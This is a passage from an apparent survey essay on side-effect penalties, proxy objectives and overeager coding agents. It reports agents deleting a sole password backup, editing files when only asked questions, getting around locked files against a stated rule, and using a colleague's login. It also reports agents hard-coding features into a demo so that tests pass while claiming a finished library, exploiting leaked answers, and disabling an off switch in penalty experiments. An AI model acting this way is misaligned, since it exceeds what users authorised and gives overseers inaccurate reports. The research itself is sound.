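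The designers therefore give the robot some auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal i, the quantity Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the robot could still collect for that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The method then takes three steps:

- penalty = sum over all i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|
- scale = sum over all i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)
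- adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale

Suppose the robot has two auxiliary goals and could collect 10 for each if it did nothing. Walking through the vase lowers the first to 4, because that goal involves the vase, and raises the second to 11, because the robot is now closer to something useful. The penalty is 6 + 1 = 7 and the scale is 20, so the ratio is 0.35. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the action reduces the robot's reward by about 0.23. A robot that gets a reward of 1 for delivering the box will then usually do better by walking around the vase.

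The robot is also penalised for becoming more able to pursue a goal, a choice Turner and colleagues made with shutdown in mind. A robot that is about to be switched off can achieve nothing afterwards, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can achieve. If only losses counted, the robot could resist correction without penalty. Krakovna and colleagues observed this in an off-switch environment borrowed from Turner and colleagues. When they compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted, an agent penalised only for losses disabled its off switch, and an agent penalised for any change did not. They warn that penalising gains can also obstruct changes that people want.

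Turner and colleagues tested the method on five gridworlds, where the agent could do damage such as pushing a crate permanently into a corner or bumping into a person. With just five random auxiliary goals, it learned to avoid such damage without being told what counted as damage. The simplest version failed the off-switch test because disabling the switch has an effect only after a delay.

### Who sets the weight

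Both methods are meant to make an agent cautious without a list of what people value, but designers still have to choose β, the weight on the penalty. In each environment, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden score representing the designer's true preferences. This is reasonable for comparing penalties in a laboratory, but a designer who had such a score would have little need for the penalty.

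Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a heavy penalty weight, λ, and lowering it until the agent does something useful, so the designer only has to recognise that the task is getting done. In their gridworlds, the agent did not finish the task when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode and with it the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal, so the penalty after scaling and weighting was λ, and the adjusted reward, 1 − λ, was negative. A designer who lowers the weight gradually may stop before side effects begin, but there may be no weight at which the agent is both useful and careful.

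*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) returns to the method and adjusts λ while the system runs, to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. The adjustment still depends on a way to recognise undesirable outcomes after they happen. That is easier than listing them all in advance, but it brings back human judgement.

### Preferences that people have already built into the world

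In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue that people forget to mention many preferences because the world already satisfies them. For example, people don't think to tell a cleaner not to break the vases when none are broken. A robot can therefore find evidence of these preferences in its surroundings. If Alice has been walking through a room for years and a fragile vase still stands on the shortest route, she has presumably been taking care to avoid it.

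*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes an algorithm that infers what Alice wants from the state in which the robot finds her room. It compares how likely she would have been to leave the room that way under different preferences. Intact vases, for example, are more likely if she dislikes breaking them than if she doesn't care. Unlike penalties on change, this method can also suggest things the robot should do. The paper describes a chore as one of the few changes people want in their house, while most others are unwelcome.

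A coding agent does something similar when it infers conventions from a repository. If every download in the billing project goes through the storage module, even though opening the file directly would have taken fewer lines, the developers probably had a reason. The agent has better evidence in one respect, because a repository records who changed what and when, often with a comment, whereas Shah and colleagues' robot has to reconstruct what Alice did from a single look at the room. If developers removed direct file access from three places last year, they almost certainly don't want the agent to add it somewhere else.

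The inference assumes that people got the world into the state they want. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), a follow-up, points out that a robot cannot tell from a messy room how clean Bob would like it if he has been too busy to clean. Many repositories present the same problem, since code written in an old way can outnumber code written in the way the team now prefers. If earlier agents wrote much of the code, it partly reflects what agents do by default, and the developers may never have looked at it.

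Krakovna and colleagues add that the method uses the starting state as its baseline, so they expect it to interfere with other sources of change, as the robot did with the sushi. The method is most convincing for things that people have deliberately maintained for a long time, such as a working login page. It is little help in deciding whether a half-finished folder is rubbish or somebody's work in progress.

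### Agents that exceed a harmless request

In *Implicit Intelligence*, a phone assistant had to avoid deleting active projects when its user asked for more free space. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied similar failures in coding agents. In the paper's illustration, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old backup that holds the only copy of the passwords to the live system. A cautious agent deletes the two pieces of rubbish and asks about the rest. Three of the four agent products in the illustration deleted the backup, and they would still have passed a check that the rubbish was gone.

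Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if it lies outside what the user authorised and either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive place, such as where keys are stored. They built 500 scenarios by varying examples written by experts, and wrote down the authorised scope and forbidden outcomes for each. They included a scenario only if a scripted careless agent caused more of the forbidden outcomes than a scripted careful one. The main experiment had about 7,500 runs with four agent products and six models.

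A smaller experiment used 76 scenarios in two versions, which differed only in whether the request stated the scope of the user's consent. All runs used Claude Code, with different models.

| Model inside Claude Code | Overeager runs with the scope stated | Overeager runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The paper's summary reports the rise from 0.0% to 17.1% for Claude Code but omits that the model was GLM-4.6. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the rise was 11.9 points. In all three cases the agents mostly respected stated boundaries, so most of the overreach in this experiment was specification failure.

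The size of the effect depends heavily on the scenarios. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 by hand, and they describe the increase as an upper bound. When they varied four other features of the scenarios at once, the gap for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. Results on this small set also varied between runs. Without the stated scope, MiniMax-M2.7 scored 21.1% in one run and 6.6% in another.

The software around the model made a larger difference. On the 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source agent that stops to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed more of its tasks, averaging 74.8% over three models compared with 69.9% for Claude Code, so doing less work does not explain its lower rate. The OpenHands figures leave out runs that exceeded the time limit, which may make its results look slightly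 better than they are.

These rates are for agents working unattended, because Qu and colleagues switched off the permission system that can block an action. They also include some false alarms. A person who rechecked 50 runs disagreed with about a quarter of the automatic verdicts of overreach, all in one type of scenario. The recheck found no overreach that the automatic check had missed.

### Counting what agents change

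Deleting a password backup is a rare and dramatic side effect. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) records smaller disturbances in about 7,400 routine tasks drawn from 115 real repositories. The tasks ask an agent to complete a function, move or delete a file, or run or test code. Eleven measures cover problems ranging from invalid syntax to changed settings.

The paper's most striking figure is that agents failed to read the necessary files properly in up to 98.5% of cases, but this is a fault in how the agents worked, not a side effect. Only some of the eleven measures concern side effects, so the average across all of them is of little use here. The following rates are for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

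| What the agent did without a request | Completing functions | Moving or deleting files | Running or testing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created a file | 4.7% | 2.0% | 79.0% |
| Modified an unrelated file | 1.0% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| Deleted a file | 0.0% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Changed the environment, for example by installing packages | 9.8% | 11.0% | 28.0% |

Whether anyone would object varies from row to row. An extra test script is usually a nuisance at worst, and some developers would be glad to have it, but a lost file is much more serious. Do and colleagues count changes outside the request, but whether a change is a side effect also depends on what the developer thinks of it.

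They also tried to prevent the changes, using Gemini 2.5 Flash in two agent frameworks. Adding general rules to the prompt, such as to inspect the relevant files first, hardly affected the average rate of misbehaviour, which went from 12.8% to 13.0% in smolagents and from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands. In smolagents, the share of runs with an unrequested deletion rose from 3.3% to 5.0%. Giving the agent narrower tools, such as one that can edit only a single function, worked better. Combining a few rules and tools selected for each task worked best, with averages of 6.1% in smolagents and 12.3% in OpenHands. OpenHands improved less partly because the agent could still use its ordinary editor and command line.

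Do and colleagues conclude that the problem is agents misusing their tools rather than lacking knowledge, and that better prompting could not solve it. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that general advice did not help one fairly old model very much. Qu and colleagues' agents often did respect a boundary when the request specified it exactly.

### Continuing real sessions

A capable model may recognise an invented scenario as a test and behave better. To try to avoid this, Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, started from 100 real, public sessions between developers and Claude Code. They cut each session at a suitable point and let a different model take over as the agent. Another model played the developer, made up the results of commands, and steered the conversation towards one of three situations. A judge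 model then scored only what happened after the cut.

Three models, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, went through all 100 sessions in all three situations, which makes 900 audits. On a scale from 1 to 10, their mean overeagerness was 1.53, 1.50 and 1.38. About seven audits in ten received a 1, the lowest possible score. The rate at which the agent did the particular thing that Lim and Neo were looking for varied enormously with the situation:

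- The agent's own login stopped working while a colleague's was available. The agents used the colleague's in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions.
- The developer only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. The agents changed files anyway in 6 to 31 sessions.
- A file that the agent needed to edit was locked. The agents got around the lock in 87 to 94 sessions.

A single overall rate of overreach would mostly reflect which situations the researchers picked. Sessions that nobody steered, such as the 20,574 that Tang and colleagues analysed, are a better guide to how often overreach happens in everyday use.

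The locked file is an ambiguous case, because an agent might take the lock for a mistake in the settings. Lim and Neo therefore repeated these audits with a project rule that agents must not edit locked files or unlock them. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never broke the rule. Kimi K3 broke it in 13 of 100 sessions, and in one of them it acknowledged the rule and then looked for a way around it. The earlier behaviour of the first two models was a specification failure, but Kimi K3's 13 violations were not, because it had been given the rule.

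The continuations seem to have been realistic. A judge comparing them with real sessions rated the continuation as more realistic 42% of the time and the original 43%, and no model stated outright that it was in a test. The verdicts on question-only sessions are less reliable. A person who rechecked ten of them disagreed with three, in which the agent had edited only comments or documentation. The same small model was also both the simulated developer and the judge, and it comes from the same company as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

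### Copying 40 lines or changing 90

It is tempting to hope that a general penalty on change could replace all the specific rules. The easiest measure of change for code is the number of lines that an agent adds or removes. Suppose that the billing project already has an endpoint for downloading receipts. It contains 40 lines that check who the customer is, handle storage errors and send the file in pieces. The invoice endpoint needs exactly the same logic, and the agent can provide it in two ways:

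1. It copies the 40 lines into the new endpoint. The change is 40 lines long, and the project now has 80 lines of download logic in two places.
2. It moves the logic into a shared function. It deletes the 40 lines, writes a function of 42 lines, and adds four lines to each endpoint to call it. The change is 40 + 42 + 8 = 90 lines long, and the project has 50 lines of download logic, with the substance in one place.

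Suppose the agent earns 1 for a working endpoint and loses 0.01 for every line changed. Copying the download logic changes 40 lines and earns 0.6, while moving it into a shared function changes 90 lines and earns 0.1. Copying earns more than sharing at any positive penalty per line, and if the penalty exceeds 0.025, the agent does best to write nothing. Yet many developers would prefer the shared function, because a bug in the download logic would then need to be fixed only once.

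Developers would not always prefer to share the code, because that means editing the receipts endpoint, which works and which the user did not mention. In Xue and colleagues' benchmark, agents asked to improve code without changing its behaviour changed it anyway in about a third of their outputs. A developer with a release tomorrow might well choose the copy. The right choice depends on when the release is, how good the tests for receipts are, and who will maintain the project, and the number of lines changed does not measure any of these.

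The more careful measures don't settle the matter either. The simplest version of relative reachability penalises neither edit, because the repository's history lets the team return to any earlier state, so it gives the agent no reason to choose the better design. Attainable utility preservation could even discourage the shared function. If the function makes many later tasks easier, it increases the agent's ability to do them, and the method penalises increases as well as decreases.

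These measures are much better suited to the password backup. No version history contained that file, so deleting it made every state in which the passwords survived unreachable and almost any goal involving the live system harder to achieve. A rule that agents must ask before destroying anything they cannot restore would provide most of this benefit without any calculation. It would protect people even from side effects they had not imagined, as long as the agent could tell what it could restore.

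Much of what the three studies counted as overreach was easy to reverse. A developer who asked why the code was slow and got an edit instead can undo it in seconds, but may still be annoyed at not getting an answer. When an agent opens a pull request under a colleague's name, anyone with access can close it, and the project has hardly changed. The colleague objects because the agent acted as her without asking. To avoid that, the agent needs to know something about how people treat one another's names, which it can't learn from a measure of how much has changed.

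## What happens when an objective omits what people care about

Penalizing an agent for changing its environment protects whatever the objective leaves out. How much protection those things need depends on what the agent would do to them without the penalty. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when an omission causes unlimited harm.

### A model with limited resources

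In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world. For software, these might be its features, security and maintainability. More of any attribute is better, but attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level, its floor. The person can change the world only through a robot. The robot receives a proxy objective, a stand-in for what the person wants, which depends on only J of the attributes (J < L). The robot then keeps changing the world until the proxy objective is as high as possible.

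If the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy objective ends at its floor. For example, if the proxy omits security and security is still above its floor, the robot could lower security a little and spend the freed resources on features. That would raise the proxy objective, so the state would not be final. The robot lowers security only because doing so frees resources for features.

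This may do little harm if the floor is high enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore prove a necessary and sufficient condition for the harm to be unlimited. The condition is that, for every level of utility, however low, the set of states that are at least that good and that the available resources allow is bounded. If it holds, optimizing any proxy objective that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. If it fails, at least one incomplete proxy objective does not have this effect.

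They also give sufficient conditions that are easier to check. Each attribute must have diminishing returns, so that the utility gained from another unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Total utility must be the sum of the attributes' separate contributions, and total resource use must be the sum of what each attribute requires. Each further unit of an attribute must also take a non-negligible amount of resources.

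### Twelve units of effort

Suppose a team has 12 units of effort to divide among features, security and maintainability, and its true utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts. Returns diminish, since going from 1 unit to 2 adds as much utility as going from 4 to 8. The proxy objective counts only features.

| Pressure on features | Features | Security | Maintainability | True utility |
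|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the best split) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.16 |
| Moderate | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3.99 |
| Full, with a floor of 0.1 | 11.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.14 |
| Full, with a floor of 0.01 | 11.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −6.73 |

Moderate pressure costs the team very little. Full pressure is ruinous, and the floor largely determines how ruinous. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 frees 0.18 units for features, which adds about 0.015 to utility, while the loss of security and maintainability subtracts 4.6. With a floor of about 0.002, utility would be −10. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define utility for negative amounts too, which logarithms do not allow, but here a floor close enough to zero has the same effect.)

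Omission alone does not cause the collapse. If true utility were the sum of the three amounts, every split in the table would be worth 12, and an all-features program would be as good as a balanced one. Each extra unit of features would be worth as much as the last, so the condition would fail.

Early progress can also be misleading. A team that starts with 2 units on features and 5 on each of the others has a utility of 3.91. As the agent shifts effort to features, utility rises to 4.16, then declines, and drops below its starting value once features take more than about 6.4 units. Someone who checked only the first few steps would conclude that the proxy objective worked. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show the same rise and fall for a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility eventually falls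 whichever two of these they put in the proxy objective.

### Three remedies

The first remedy has the robot hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so any gain in the proxy objective is a real gain. A team that had spent 2 units on features and 3 each on security and maintainability would have 4 units left. The robot could put all 4 into features, raising utility from 2.89 to 3.99, but it would never reach the best split because security and maintainability would stay at 3. It would also need to know which attributes to leave alone, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

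The second remedy lets the person watch and replace the proxy objective at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the robot may be wasteful, because the robot could wreck security for a tiny gain in features before the person reacts. The person's only safe choice is then to switch it off at once. But if the robot gives up only as much of one attribute as it needs to gain in another, and changes the world slowly enough, the person can guarantee steady improvement by always naming the attributes where another unit of effort would add most. With features at 6 and security and maintainability at 3 each, those are security and maintainability.

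Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, the person names the attributes where another unit would add the most and the least value, and the robot trades one off against the other while leaving the rest alone. From 6, 3 and 3, trading features against security gives 4.5, 4.5 and 3. Trading features against maintainability then gives 3.75, 4.5 and 3.75, and further steps approach 4, 4 and 4.

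Developers already do something like this when they read an agent's work and ask for corrections, but the guarantee assumes the person can see every attribute and knows its current value.

### An objective that mentions everything

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that a proxy objective may be unsafe even if it includes every attribute and gets their relative importance only slightly wrong. The paper addresses Sven Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only objectives that omit an attribute.

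Cross and colleagues imagine researchers who deploy an agent only if its values pass a test of similarity to human values. The agent then optimises the world with ever greater power. They call its values catastrophic if, in the limit, any way of optimising for them drives human value to its lowest possible level. They study three kinds of similarity test:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent and the humans may disagree about only a small share of them. If humans rate no state as perfect, disagreement about a single state is enough for catastrophe. In one example, an agent sets two railway switches. It agrees with the humans about three of the four settings but ranks the fourth, in which two trains collide, as the best.
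- The world is continuous, and the two sets of values may differ by more than a small tolerance only in a small share of states. However strict the test, some catastrophic values pass it. An agent could share human values almost everywhere but give the highest rating to the worst state and those right next to it.
- The agent values every attribute that humans value, but may trade them off differently. If the possible amounts are limited, some agent that passes will settle on the worst of the efficient states, meaning those where no attribute can rise without another falling.

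The example of twelve units of effort fits the third result. Every split that uses all twelve is efficient, including 11.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Suppose the objective is twice the features plus security plus maintainability. It includes all three, but a unit of effort always scores more if it goes to features, so full optimisation leads to the split of 11.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the objective is instead twice the logarithm of features plus the logarithms of the other two, full optimisation leads to 6, 3 and 3, with a utility of 3.99. Both objectives have the same wrong weights, but the second does far less harm because it has the right diminishing returns.

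Cross and colleagues acknowledge that these theorems show that catastrophic values can pass the tests, but not how likely training is to produce such values. They call the construction in the second case unnatural and expect the most natural values that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They suggest designs that optimise less, such as a quantilizer, which chooses among the better actions instead of always taking the best.

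### Tests as the proxy objective

Much of a coding agent's training is reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes basing the reward on whether the code passes all the tests as a standard way to train software agents. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) reports that methods for training code generation share functional correctness as their main reward, and recommends using preference-based rewards only for secondary goals.

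A reward like this ignores whatever the tests leave out. Developers can improve the tests, and *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an automated judge that screens out training tasks whose tests do not match their instructions. This makes the reward more faithful to the request, but even tests that match a request perfectly leave out whatever the request leaves out.

Training on tests therefore meets the first condition of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an incomplete objective. Diminishing returns are plausible too, since the first check on a file name matters much more than the tenth. The floor, or how bad the outcome can get, varies by project. A leaked password file could ruin a firm, but a script that runs once on one laptop can be insecure and badly organised without doing much harm.

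Competition for resources is less clear-cut. Checking who owns an invoice takes a line or two and hardly delays the feature. When a quality takes this little effort, a reward based on tests gives the agent no reason to provide it or to sacrifice it. Some competition does exist, since agents in several of the experiments described earlier produced fewer working programs when given requirements about security and clean code.

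Of the model's assumptions, complete optimisation fits coding agents least well. Training on tests starts from a language model that has already learned from human code, so qualities the tests omit start well above their minimum. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrote secure code in about two thirds of its working BaxBench solutions without any reminder about security. Training also stops long before it has removed everything the tests ignore.

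Maintainability does not seem to be near its lowest possible level either, although agents' code deteriorates over repeated edits. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 requests, with each request building on the last. On average, the agents completed 95% of the requests when given them separately, but 51% in chains. The rate fell because agents declared a request done when their own tests passed, and later work inherited the mistakes those tests had missed. Bad code was not the reason, since the agents' code, once checked, was nearly as good a base for later requests as human code.

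### More passes and more unnecessary edits

A good way to find out what test-based rewards do is to train a model on them and measure something they leave out. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) did this for bug fixing in *PreciseCoder*. Developers want a fix that leaves correct code alone, but a test only checks whether the final program works.

The researchers trained three open models from the Qwen family on programs with one faulty line. For each program, the model made several attempts, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. One version of the training rewarded only passing the tests. The other added a score for precise editing, which was high when the model fixed the bug and changed few unnecessary lines. The researchers could calculate this score because they had the correct repair for every bug. They tested the models on new buggy programs and asked them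 to fix programs that were already correct. The table shows results for the smallest and largest models.

| Model and reward | Bugs fixed | Edited lines that were needed | Lines edited per task | Correct programs left alone | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 36.5% | 35.8% | 15.3 | 30.6% | 19.3% |
| 4B, tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| 4B, tests and precise editing | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% | 13.5% |
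| 27B, before training | 72.9% | 49.8% | 7.4 | 31.1% | 15.5% |
| 27B, tests only | 76.3% | 43.2% | 7.9 | 26.9% | 12.6% |
| 27B, tests and precise editing | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 | 45.8% | 11.1% |

Training on tests alone made the models fix more bugs, but a smaller share of their edits was necessary, and they left fewer correct programs unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model roughly predicts this. Two other measures do not fit it. The models broke fewer correct programs after training, presumably because they had become better programmers. The claim that training with this reward makes models edit more is also only partly true. During training, the 4B model's average edit grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines after its pass rate had levelled off. On the new programs, though, the 4B model edited slightly less than before training, and only the 27B model edited slightly more.

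Besides omission, another explanation for the fall in restraint is that every program in the training set had a bug, so a model that always changed something was never wrong to do so.

The version trained with the added score fixed about as many bugs as the version trained only on tests and edited far fewer lines, which suggests that passing tests and editing precisely hardly compete. In the terms of the model, there was spare effort that the reward had not directed toward precision. When the reward simply penalised the number of edited lines instead, the two smaller models fixed fewer bugs. The added score depends on knowing the correct repair, which is easy for a planted one-line bug, but nobody has a list of correct lines for an invoice endpoint.

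### Passing the tests without building the library

An agent can also make passing tests its goal within a single task, after training. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave GitHub Copilot's command-line agent a working data table written with React, a web framework. The agent had to rebuild it as a reusable library for another framework, Angular. The instructions explicitly required reusable building blocks instead of one big demo.

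The researchers had 222 tests of how the table should behave. Because a library does nothing by itself, the tests ran against a demo application that was supposed to use it. In one condition the agent had no access to the tests. In another it could run them and see which passed, but not read their code, and the prompt described them as a development aid and not the goal. In the third the agent could also run the tests, but the prompt left out that caution and some other guidance. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each did the task three times per condition, for 18 runs.

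Ma and colleagues then checked whether four functions of the table worked through the library or whether the agent had written them straight into the demo. The functions were selecting, sorting, resizing columns and navigating with the keyboard.

| Condition | Claude's scores (of 222) | GPT's scores (of 222) | Runs with a function built into the demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
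| Tests, with the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 6 |
| Tests, without the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 | 5 of 6 |

The run that scored 161 never used the tests. In the other eleven runs with access, the score was nearly perfect whether or not the library worked. To confirm this, the researchers disabled library functions and ran the tests again. When they disabled column resizing in one GPT run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, because the demo had its own copy. The same change to a Claude library that the demo did use made 12 of the 29 fail. One GPT run produced no library, only a single file of 1,758 lines, yet the agent's final report described a finished set of reusable parts.

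Claude also skipped ordinary good practices when it had the tests. In the three runs without them, it always included the file needed to publish the library, wrote 10 or 11 test files and switched on strict type checking. In the six runs with them, it never included that file or wrote test files, and it switched on strict type checking only once. This happened even in the four runs where the library worked.

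These results also apply to stated requirements. The user had asked for a reusable library, and the agents neglected it because the tests did not measure it. As in the effort example, the tests raised the behaviour score, here by 33 to 74 points, while reusability sometimes fell to its minimum. The tests would help a user who only needed a working table, but a user who needed a library could end up without one.

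The zero in the first row is partly a result of the design, because agents without the tests did not build a demo and so had nowhere else to put the functions. The result on loss of good practice does not have this weakness. The study is also small and covers one task, and *Building to the Test* leaves open whether training on test rewards causes the behaviour. Pressure from users can have a similar effect. In a preliminary task in *Chasing the Public Score*, users repeatedly asked for a higher score on public data whose answers were in the workspace. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited those answers within ten rounds.

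### Rewarding quality as well as tests

Some developers now include quality in the reward. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a method that Xiaomi uses to train its MiMo models. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task and two pass. The average reward is 0.5, so each passing attempt gets a credit of 0.5 and each failing one gets −0.5. A second model then inspects the attempts, runs checks where necessary, and ranks the passing ones based on whether the approach suits the task, how precise and small the change is, whether it has side effects, and whether it is consistent with the rest of the project.

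If the grader gives the better attempt a factor of 1 and the other 0.5, the credits become 0.67 and 0.33. They still add up to 1, so training rewards success as strongly as before but favours the better solution. When Dong and colleagues reduced the credit of worse solutions without keeping the total constant, the agents' attempts grew longer and their results became unstable.

The agent trained with the full method passed more tests late in training on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long tasks, and used fewer steps than an agent trained on tests alone. This is more evidence that quality and function need not conflict much. However, the grader's criteria are also a proxy objective. They do not mention security or speed, and a preference for small changes could favour copying 40 lines over moving them into a shared function. The grader is also a language model, so it may miss the same problems as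 the agent.

Rewarding code quality instead of passing tests fails in the opposite way. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, cites work in which the objective rewarded only code quality and omitted features, so the model produced empty programs or comments, which have no flaws. The review found no well-documented study that trained a model on a learned reward for readability and maintainability and then measured those qualities independently.

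*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) comes closer for security. During training, the model earns the usual reward for passing tests plus a security reward, which it loses only if a prepared attack succeeds. The researchers then score it on 164 new tasks, using security tests not used in the reward.

### What would show that more training makes things worse

Agents' code has many flaws that tests do not catch, but that alone does not show that stronger optimisation is making the code worse. Newer models could be improving on everything, but faster on what the tests measure. The security figures for successive models fit this pattern, as working solutions and secure solutions have both become more common. But those models also differ in size, data and much else, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of training on tests.

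A better experiment would train one model with a reward based only on passing tests and save a copy at regular intervals. Each copy would attempt the same tasks, with requests that do not mention security, speed or maintainability. Researchers would then assess those qualities with measures that were never part of the reward, such as attacks, timings and reviews by maintainers who do not know which copy wrote the code. To tell whether any decline comes from the omission or from long training in general, they would compare the results with those of a second model, trained for just as long with a reward that includes quality. If the harm that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe occurred, the unmentioned qualities would fall in absolute terms while the pass rate kept rising.

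The comparison would have to use tasks that every copy can solve. Suppose an early copy solves 100 easy tasks, 60 of them securely. A later copy solves the same 100, again 60 securely, plus 50 harder ones, 10 of them securely. The secure share of its working solutions falls from 60% to 47%, although its code for the original 100 tasks is no less secure.

Running every copy again with the requirements stated would show whether any decline is a specification failure or a capability failure. The researchers would also need many copies, because utility in the model rises before it falls. Comparing only the first and last copies could show an improvement even if the model had been better halfway through.

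## Whether agents miss unstated requirements or notice and drop them

An agent may deliver the invoice endpoint without an ownership check because it never considered who owns an invoice. Or it may have written the check, seen the download test fail because the test customer owned no invoices, and deleted the check to make the test pass. The delivered code is the same and equally dangerous to customers, but the remedies differ. A sentence about ownership in the request would probably have helped in the first case, but in the second the agent already knew that ownership mattered.

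Deleting the check is a weighing failure, meaning the agent recognised a requirement and gave it up for something else. The agent had both the information, which is missing in a specification failure, and the ability, which is missing in a capability failure.

The security experiments stated the requirement and ran the task again, which exposes capability failures. It does not separate specification failures from weighing failures, because the agent learns both what the requirement is and that the user cares about it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote more secure servers when it was given a general reminder to follow security best practices. The reminder may have made the model think of protections it had overlooked, or give more weight to protections it had considered and left out.

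Researchers can also check whether the agent mentioned the requirement while it worked, in its reasoning, a code comment or a message to the user. They can remove whatever competes with the requirement and see whether the agent then meets it. For the invoice endpoint, they would give the test customer an invoice, so that the ownership check no longer breaks the test.

| Kind of failure | Does the agent name the requirement unprompted? | What happens if the request states it? | What happens if nothing competes with it? |
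|---|---|---|---|
| Capability failure | Perhaps | The agent still fails | The agent still fails |
| Specification failure | No | The agent usually meets it | The agent still misses it |
| Weighing failure | Yes, if it writes down its reasons | The agent may or may not meet it | The agent meets it |

Agents do not write down everything that influences them, so an agent's silence about a requirement is only weak evidence that it missed it. An agent that names a requirement and then fails to meet it may have tried and made a mistake, rather than dropped the requirement. Zhao and colleagues' agent often wrote a security flaw after listing the right type of weakness, but nothing suggests that it traded security for another aim, and it may just have written a poor defence.

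### Where a failed run first goes wrong

In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) tried to find the stage at which unsuccessful runs go wrong. They took 163 tasks (113 bug fixes and 50 new features) from the histories of 31 Python and Java projects. Each task includes the original request and the change the project's developers eventually merged. GPT-5.4 compared the two and drafted a list of points that a correct solution needed but the request left out, and two of the researchers reviewed every point. A task has 4.53 such points on average.

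One request concerns OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up tables of data. When OpenRefine imports a tab-separated file, it strips the spaces from the start and end of each entry, even if the user has switched this off. The same part of the program also imports comma-separated files, which the request does not mention. The unstated requirement is that OpenRefine must keep importing those files as it does now. A careful newcomer could work that out, much as one could work out that no other endpoint should change when the firm asks for invoice downloads.

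Zhou and colleagues ran three agent frameworks with six models each and gave every combination two attempts at each task. On average, 31.5% of the runs succeeded. For each failure, a language model read the record of the run and assigned the failure to the earliest stage that had gone wrong:

- Requirement failures, in which the agent misunderstood or missed what the task needed, made up 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, depending on the combination.
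- Coding failures made up 7.4% to 37.4%.
- Planning failures made up 5.5% to 17.8%.

In a sample of 50 failures, the model chose the same stage as human reviewers in 46.

Zhou and colleagues' method assigns each failure to its earliest mistake, which raises the share attributed to the requirement stage. Suppose an agent changes how both kinds of OpenRefine file are handled and also makes a coding error that breaks the import. The method counts this only as a requirement failure, though the run would still have failed if the agent had understood the request better. The 24.5% to 46.0% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of failures that better understanding could fix than to an estimate of that share.

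The unstated points are also mostly about what the software does. Zhou and colleagues sorted them into six categories, based on interviews with ten experienced engineers. Functional intent, business rules, interfaces and the meaning of data structures account for about three quarters of the points (3.34 of 4.53 on average). The other two categories are technical context and the structure and naming of code. Security and speed have no category of their own. SWE-RPG is good evidence that agents miss functional details, but weak evidence about whether they overlook security checks.

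Some of the points may have been impossible to guess. The reviewers checked each point against evidence that included the merged change, which the agents could not see. No human newcomer attempted the tasks, so it is hard to know how many of the misses a competent one would have avoided.

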